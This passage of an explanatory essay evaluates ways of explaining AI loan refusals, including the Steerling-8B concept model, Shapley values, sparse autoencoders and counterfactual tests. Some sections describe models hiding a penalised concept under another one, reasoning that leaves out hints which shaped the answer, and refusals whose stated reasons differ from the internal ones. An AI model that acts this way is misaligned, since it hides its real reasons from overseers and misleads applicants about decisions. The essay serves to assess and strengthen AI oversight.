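The tests also differed from a loan decision. Guide Labs injected concepts at a strength chosen to have a visible effect, whereas the activation of "delinquency" depended on the loan application. The test texts could turn to any topic, so a model that started writing about late payments would score well. A loan decision is a choice between two words, and a concept that makes a text more about debt does not necessarily make refusal more likely.

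The extra training makes the results harder to use as evidence about ordinary decisions. Injecting "delinquency" now activates that concept because Guide Labs penalised the model whenever it didn't. This is useful for controlling the model, but it is little evidence of whether a missed payment activates the concept, or whether the concept then affects the verdict.

Both tests measured only the effect of strengthening a concept. Guide Labs ran them itself, using an automated judge that had also written many of the tags behind the concepts. For explaining a loan refusal, the more relevant experiment is to weaken a concept from its natural strength and count how many refusals become approvals. The model's weights and code are public, so an outside group could run this experiment on real loan applications.

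### Whether training can produce only the look of interpretability

A forum post about the Guide Labs release raised a more basic objection. Steerling-8B is trained to make its concept activations match labels. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model will learn to produce concept activations that look sensible but have no causal effect on its decisions, which would depend on other computation.

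A Hacker News user called adebayoj, presumably Julius Adebayo, one of Steerling-8B's makers, answered the same objection by saying that the model scores words directly from the combination of its concepts. Since that step is linear, one can calculate the exact effect of any concept on the logit of any token. On this view, the architecture itself guarantees the causal effect.

The reply is right about the last step, although the calculated effect appears only if the residual stays fixed. It doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The 32 layers could arrive at a refusal for one reason, and the module could then extract from the resulting hidden state plausible concepts that don't reflect that reason. Those concepts would contribute to the logit exactly as calculated, but the table would still misrepresent why the hidden state favoured "deny".

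Guide Labs also reports in its release post that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. This result can't establish whether the named concepts caused the output, because a model can hold information without using it, as Guide Labs itself points out when criticising probes.

However, the comparison with the forbidden technique seems too harsh. The technique is most dangerous when training penalises a model for visible signs of bad behaviour, because this encourages hiding the signs without changing the behaviour. Guide Labs mostly rewarded the model for recognising topics such as tourism or gradient descent, which creates little incentive to hide them. The danger would be greater if a lender trained the model further with a penalty for activating "race" in loan decisions. The model might most easily avoid that penalty by encoding the same information under a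 different concept.

Guide Labs also has an incentive problem if it starts to optimise its published measures, which include the share of the score that comes from concepts and the match between a concept's name and the words it makes more likely. Neither measures whether a concept's activation depends on the right facts in the input. A regulator investigating causes should therefore choose tests that the developer didn't train the model to pass, such as changing the facts in real applications.

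### Whether there is only one causal explanation

To explain how the application led to the concept activations, an examiner would need to study the earlier layers. Existing methods for doing this may support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a neural network can meet the usual standards.

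The networks studied were small enough to check almost every possibility. One of them computed XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if only the first condition is true. It could also test for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. A causal explanation should say which procedure the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

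Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies for explaining how a small network computes XOR, and found thousands of incompatible explanations that met the field's standards. The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers without the rest, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with a procedure and look for neurons that, when altered, behave like its steps. They tried just two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

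When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

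These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem might not carry over to language models. They add that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scale should show why. That seems fair, because although a language model learns a vast number of tasks at once, which might narrow the possible explanations, it also has far more parts from which to build one.

Madsen and colleagues cite this work to support their own approach. They argue that if methods applied after training can't identify a unique explanation, developers should fix the form of the explanation during training. A practical advantage of this is that experts hired by the lender and the applicant would get the same breakdown from the same run of Steerling-8B, whereas they might find different circuits in an ordinary model.

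But the two experts would agree because Guide Labs chose the concepts and the method of division, not because other divisions fail. A second training run with the same concept library could also give different amounts. Delinquency might add 1.1 to the gap in one model and 0.5 in another that refuses the same people. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that parameters differ between runs and that only the interface stays the same. The experts could also still disagree about the earlier layers, because one circuit could suggest that the address affected "delinquency" and another that it didn't.

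How much this matters depends on what the examiner needs. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of the loan model both predict that it would still refuse the applicant if the address were different, the examiner may not need to choose between them. The choice matters when their predictions differ for an untested application.

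Méloux and colleagues suggest causal abstraction for those who want a stricter standard. Researchers treat a simple explanation as a causal model and check whether it behaves like the network under matching interventions. In the loan case, the simple model might be "deny if either delinquency or neighbourhood counts strongly against the applicant". To test it, a researcher could run the network on a second applicant with a clean payment record, then copy the part of the hidden state that represents delinquency from that run into the first applicant's run. The simple model predicts that the network will still refuse the loan, because neighbourhood still counts against the applicant. If the researcher also copies in the part for neighbourhood from the run of someone in a mostly White area, the simple model predicts an approval.

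Repeating this test for many pairs of applicants gives the share of correct predictions. The copied values come from real applications, which avoids the problem of setting "income" to zero. But copying activations inside the concept module while freezing the residual would reveal little, because the logit is computed from their sum and must change as predicted. The test is informative only if the activations are copied in earlier layers, where the prediction can be wrong.

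Even a perfect score wouldn't be enough, because incompatible explanations of the XOR networks passed this kind of test. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction also requires the explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A lender would have to justify ignoring the unknown concepts and the residual, for example by showing that decisions stay the same when these parts are swapped between applicants. In the invented refusal, they subtract only 0.2 from the gap between "deny" and the alternative. But with delinquency set to zero, "deny" wins by just 0.1, so a slightly larger change against it in those parts would reverse the decision.

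## How other explanations of a decision compare

A lender can explain a refusal without a model like Steerling-8B. Several other methods work on almost any language model, including far more capable ones, and in one alternative design the language model doesn't make the decision at all. An examiner should compare a concept decomposition with these alternatives by asking what each would show about this refusal and how it could mislead.

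### Scoring the facts in the application

Input attribution divides the score among parts of the application instead of concepts, so it names facts that the applicant can check.

The best-known method uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. To find out how much the missed payment and the address each added to the gap of 1.2 between "deny" and "approve", the lender would run the model on four versions of the application.

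| Facts left in the application | Gap between "deny" and "approve" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.4 |
| Address only | −0.2 |
| Missed payment only | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.2 |

Restoring the missed payment first raises the gap by 1.2, and restoring it after the address raises the gap by 1.4. The missed payment's Shapley value is the average, 1.3. The same calculation gives the address 0.3. With 20 facts there would be over a million versions to run, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

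The two values add up to 1.6, the difference between the first and last rows. As with concepts, the method guarantees an exact total, so the match is not evidence of quality. But the lender gets each value by running the whole model on an altered application, so the values reflect the 32 layers that a concept decomposition leaves out.

The main weakness of Shapley values is that they depend on the baseline, meaning whatever replaces a fact when the lender takes it out. In a points system, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline group's average. The two methods in the commentary on Regulation B therefore amount to Shapley values with different baselines, and in the invented points example they produced different main reasons for the same refusal.

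Choosing a substitute for part of the input is harder with text, because a paragraph about someone's job can't be replaced with an average as a number can. Madsen and colleagues object that common substitutes, such as random tokens, are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the result partly reflects how the model responds to unfamiliar input.

Integrated gradients, the method they use to score input words, also needs a baseline. It averages the slope of the gap over small steps from an input's baseline value b to its real value x:

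share of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average slope of the gap with respect to xᵢ)

The model represents each word as a set of numbers, and the method adds up the shares of those numbers to get the word's share. It usually needs far fewer runs of the model than Shapley values do, but its intermediate steps don't correspond to real text.

Among explanation methods, credit companies have shown the most interest in Shapley values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The procedure ranks equally long lists of possible reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They find that the rules and purpose of the notices support some of the bank's choices, but that neither these nor the method's mathematical properties settle the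 rest.

For a model that takes a dozen fields from a form, Shapley values with a stated baseline probably suit a notice better than concept contributions do. The advantage shrinks when the application includes long passages of text.

### The model's own account of its reasons

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model writes itself. It comes in sentences, which the applicant can dispute, but it can leave out whatever changed the model's answer.

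To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases in which the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 open reasoning models. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. In the rest, the reasoning omitted something known to have affected the answer. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

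Even these rates depend on the automated judging procedure. With a different procedure, the rate for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, while the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from 81.0% to 71.9%. A lender that quoted such a rate for its own model would need to explain how it obtained the figure.

An examiner of a real refusal also has a harder job than these researchers, who had planted the hint and knew what to look for. If the reasoning for the refused applicant discusses only late payments, the examiner can't tell from the text whether the address mattered too. Written reasoning is a good source of suspicions to test, but it can't show that the lender is innocent of them.

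Reading the model's internal state can sometimes fill such gaps. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) trained an assistant to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One part of the assistant compresses the model's internal state at each token into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The other part receives only those concepts and the question. The assistant detected the use of secret hints that the model didn't disclose when asked. When the model refused harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, whereas the assistant cited legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active in these cases.

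That is a promising way to find leads, but the concept names need the same caution as Steerling-8B's. In one example, the assistant had to say which gender the model assumed for a user. The helpful concepts included one described as the name "Luis" and another as the token "Jeff", though neither name appeared in the conversation. An examiner relying on those descriptions would not have guessed that the concepts held information about gender.

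### Features found in a finished model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It rewrites each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions d from a large dictionary, each with a weight z:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the hidden state h closely while giving few directions nonzero weights. People or language models then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. In Steerling-8B's terms, all the concepts are unknown concepts, and the error in reproducing h is the residual. A lender could train an autoencoder on its model's last hidden states, find a direction for late payments, and calculate how much it added to the model's score for "deny".

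In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They first built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions. In a more realistic setting, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the hidden states. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. A dictionary can therefore reproduce hidden states fairly well without containing most of the directions they were built from.

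They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. These baselines scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features identified a topic (0.69 against 0.72). The baselines also matched ordinary autoencoders on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features can change one fact in a model's output without changing others. For example, an edit might change the country given for Paris to Japan but leave the language spoken there as French.

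The most successful "random" baseline was only partly random, because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. When the directions were fixed, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders, which suggests that learning helps. But fixed random directions still did surprisingly well, so one successful edit to a feature called "late payments" would be weak evidence that the model uses that feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

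Other work points both ways:

- *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders often get similar scores on models with random weights, which have learned nothing.
- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends autoencoders against an earlier benchmark. With a different way of choosing labels, their features had a "surprisingly causal impact" on predictions and performed on par with a fine-tuning method.
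- Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested 83 concepts in GPT-2 small. Of the features that matched a concept, 14% had no causal effect.
- *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on an astronomy model. All of them steered it better than a random direction did, but results differed by up to 18.4 percentage points between dictionaries that differed only in their random seed.

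Sensitivity to the seed is the most awkward finding for a lender, because an applicant's expert could train a second autoencoder on the same model and get different features. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song about interpretability research, explains that more careful training wouldn't fully solve this, because more than one dictionary is generally possible even with no reproduction error and a fixed number of active features.

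Madsen and colleagues cite the random baselines as a reason to distrust autoencoders. The argument also applies to Steerling-8B. Its concepts need to do better than arbitrary ones on the measures Guide Labs reports. A regulator could ask the company to train a small copy with concept directions held near random values and publish how far its scores fall.

Banks have begun to explore these tools. Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays but write in their own names, covered the subject in *Beyond the black box*, published in September by the trade publication Risk.net. A later podcast, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026), presents their method as a way to monitor AI.

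The experiments in the preprint *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) are small. In one, Tatsat and Shater gave GPT-2 the text "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely" and calculated how each layer would rank possible next words. The early layers ranked "fall" above "rise", and the later ones ranked "rise" higher. In another, they copied internal values between runs on two versions of a sentence to find which parts of GPT-2 most influenced the answer. Their printed example changes the predicted word from "increase" to "decrease" but leaves the fact about the company's revenue the same. A lender would need to change the fact, for instance by removing the missed payment.

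Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that financial firms don't yet widely use such methods in real systems. Their experiments show that the tools can run on financial text, but don't establish that the tools can explain why a particular applicant didn't get a loan.

### Changing one fact and running the system again

An examiner can learn a lot about a decision without looking inside the model. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, and changing only the address turns "deny" into "approve", the address was a but-for cause of the refusal. This test covers the whole system, including any retrieved files, written reasoning and cut-off, and doesn't depend on how the model's internal variables are labelled.

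The test can also show whether a remedy works. Agarwal and colleagues reran their 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications with instructions meant to prevent bias. One version told the models that the neighbourhood's demographic make-up must not influence the decision or the reasons. None of the instructions consistently reduced the differences in refusals, and some increased them, so a lender could not have relied on them to fix the problem.

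Deciding what counts as one fact is hard. Agarwal and colleagues changed both the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. They kept the incomes within a 10% tolerance, so the minority share is the more likely cause, but they would have needed to change each figure alone to separate the two effects.

Facts about a person are also linked. If an examiner deletes a missed payment but leaves the low credit score it caused, the application becomes inconsistent, which may affect the model's output. Raising the score as well avoids this, but then the test no longer isolates the missed payment. Both versions can be worth running, as long as the examiner reports which one produced the result.

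Random outputs make it harder to tell whether a change to an application affected the decision. If the software draws its answer at random and the model gives "deny" a probability of 77%, two runs of the same application would produce a refusal followed by an approval about 18% of the time. If a new address lowers the probability to 65%, the examiner would need roughly 220 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reading the probabilities directly is much quicker, but it works less well when the model reasons in writing first, because each run produces different reasoning. *As LLMs spread, quants confront 'lexical risk'* (Mannix, 2026) reports that users find the uncertainty in generative models hard to measure.

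A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the answer may stay the same if another fact was enough for a refusal by itself. The examiner should therefore check whether the margin of the decision changed, as well as the answer. Even an unchanged margin may not rule out bias inside the model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) argues that bias remained inside a model that approved mortgages equally often for applicants with typically Black and typically White names, with no significant difference in the margins of its decisions. Such bias wouldn't have harmed the applicants in the test, but it is a reason to repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

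The test also covers only the facts that someone thinks to check. It provides excellent evidence about whether a suspected fact, such as the address, affected the decision, but the lender still needs another way to choose and rank the reasons in a notice.

### Letting a simple model decide

A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts from the application, such as the applicant's income, debts and length of residence, along with the line that supports each one. A scorecard, not the model, then awards points for those facts. In the invented points example, the applicant needed 70 points and got 45, and anyone with the scorecard can see which facts could have earned the other 25.

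This design divides the explanation into parts that people can check. The applicant can compare the extracted facts with a payslip, and the examiner can recalculate the score by hand. The commentary's methods for choosing reasons apply directly. The language model might still miss a debt or misread a date, but these are factual errors that the applicant can recognise.

The protection depends on the language model extracting facts rather than making judgements. If the lender asks it to rate "employment stability" from 1 to 10, it can give a lower rating to someone from a minority neighbourhood, and the scorecard will pass on that bias as a difference in employment stability. The examiner should therefore run paired applications through the extraction step too, to check that changing the address changes only the extracted address.

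The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, a lender could use the explanation and discard the model. She also rejected the assumption that simple models have to be less accurate, since the difference is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful and well chosen. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

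The first argument is weaker against Steerling-8B because its breakdown isn't a separate model. The second applies, because a lender that can get equally good decisions from a scorecard has little reason to accept unnamed concepts and a residual.

One objection is that Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns tables of meaningful inputs, while a loan file can also contain letters and explanations. Gao and colleagues note that simple models on their own have done poorly on complex language tasks. Extracting facts from the text avoids this problem only for facts on the lender's list. If an applicant explains that a payment was late because of a hospital stay, the explanation can't improve their score unless the scorecard has a field for it.

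Simple models can also discriminate. A scorecard that gives points for living in certain postcodes has a visible rule, but visibility doesn't make the rule fairer. It helps mainly because a regulator can object to the rule before the lender refuses anyone.

A lender that finds a scorecard too crude has options short of a language model. A generalised additive model replaces each fixed number of points with a curve, so that the first missed payment can cost more than the fifth. Gao and colleagues describe extensions that add terms for pairs of facts:

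score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A term that combines two inputs, such as debt and income, can make debt matter more when income is low, and the lender can still plot that term and show the plot to an examiner.

Bottleneck classifiers built from language models are a compromise. In CB-LLM (Sun et al., 2025), a language model scores a text on a list of concepts, and a simple final layer turns those scores into a category. A version that generates text adds an unlabelled pathway. Gao and colleagues explain that adversarial training removes concept information from that pathway so that the model can't bypass the named concepts.

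For a choice between "approve" and "deny", the classifier seems a better fit than Steerling-8B because it doesn't need tens of thousands of concepts or a residual for writing fluent text. But its concept scores are still open to leakage. A score of 0.7 for "unstable income" is also harder to dispute than an extracted statement that the applicant changed jobs twice in 2025.

### When accurate explanations disagree

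Two equally accurate models can refuse the same people for different reasons, for instance when people with late payments mostly live in the same few neighbourhoods. If delinquency contributed 0.5 instead of 1.1 in a second model, and neighbourhood contributed 1.2 instead of 0.6, the applicant's gap would still be 1.2, but the notice would give a different main reason. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

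A lender that trained both models could choose the first because its reasons look better. The notices would describe that model accurately, but the lender would have improved its explanations without changing who gets a loan. This would show up in a comparison of refusal rates between groups but not in the notices.

Methods can also disagree about a single model. Suppose the gap depends on loan size L and debt D, each measured from a baseline of zero, according to this formula:

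gap = L × D² + 0.2 × L

For an applicant with L = 1 and D = 1, the gap is 1.2. Shapley values attribute 0.7 to loan size and 0.5 to debt, while integrated gradients attribute 0.53 to loan size and 0.67 to debt. Both methods use the same baseline and each pair of numbers adds up to 1.2, but they rank the reasons in opposite orders because they divide the combined effect of loan size and debt differently. Nothing in the model determines which division is right. A purely additive scorecard has no combined effect to divide, so the two methods always agree, which also supports Rudin's argument.

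Testing which explanation is more faithful may not resolve the dispute. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are easy to apply to a loan decision. Sufficiency measures whether the model still favours refusal when it sees only the facts in the explanation, and comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those facts are missing.

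Suppose an application for a large loan mentions a missed payment twice, in a credit summary and in the applicant's letter. Without any of these facts, the gap is −0.2. Either mention adds 1.0, as do both together, and the loan size adds 0.4. The credit summary alone produces a gap of 0.8 and the loan size alone produces 0.2, so the summary is the better explanation by sufficiency. But the loan size is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the gap by 0.4. Removing the summary changes nothing, since the letter still mentions the missed payment.

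Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves some choices open that the setting has to justify, though they don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They also cite earlier warnings that this ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. For example, a lender could try several methods on a disputed refusal and report the most convenient result without stating anything false.

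Madsen and colleagues present their fixed concept library as a partial answer, because the concepts and the rule for adding them up stay the same from one training run to the next. This removes some of a lender's freedom, since the lender couldn't invent a flattering concept after a complaint, or switch from Shapley values to integrated gradients while claiming to follow the same procedure.

Even with one model and one run, the lender has quite a lot of freedom in how it ranks the concepts. Suppose that among applicants the model narrowly approved, the average contributions to the gap were 0.6 for delinquency, −0.9 for income and 0.4 for neighbourhood. The lender could then rank the concepts named in the hypothetical refusal in at least three ways.

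| Basis for the ranking | Delinquency | Income | Neighbourhood | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to "deny" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Delinquency, income |
| Amount added to the gap | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Delinquency, neighbourhood |
| Amount added to the gap, compared with narrowly approved applicants | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Income, delinquency |

Neighbourhood appears among the main reasons only in the second ranking. A lender worried about a discrimination complaint could choose the third ranking, which resembles a method in the commentary, and defend that choice with a respectable argument.

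The library fixes the names of its concepts, but because it is large, a lender also has to choose how to combine them into reasons. If three related concepts about debt each added 0.3 to the gap, each would rank below neighbourhood, but a lender that grouped them as "debt" could rank their total of 0.9 above it.

Guide Labs' claim is right about the vocabulary and the arithmetic, but too optimistic if it means that the reasons themselves are settled. A lender could settle most of what remains by recording its model version, comparison group, grouping of concepts and number of reasons before it decides any applications, and giving that record to its supervisor. This precaution doesn't require a concept library and would help just as much with Shapley values.
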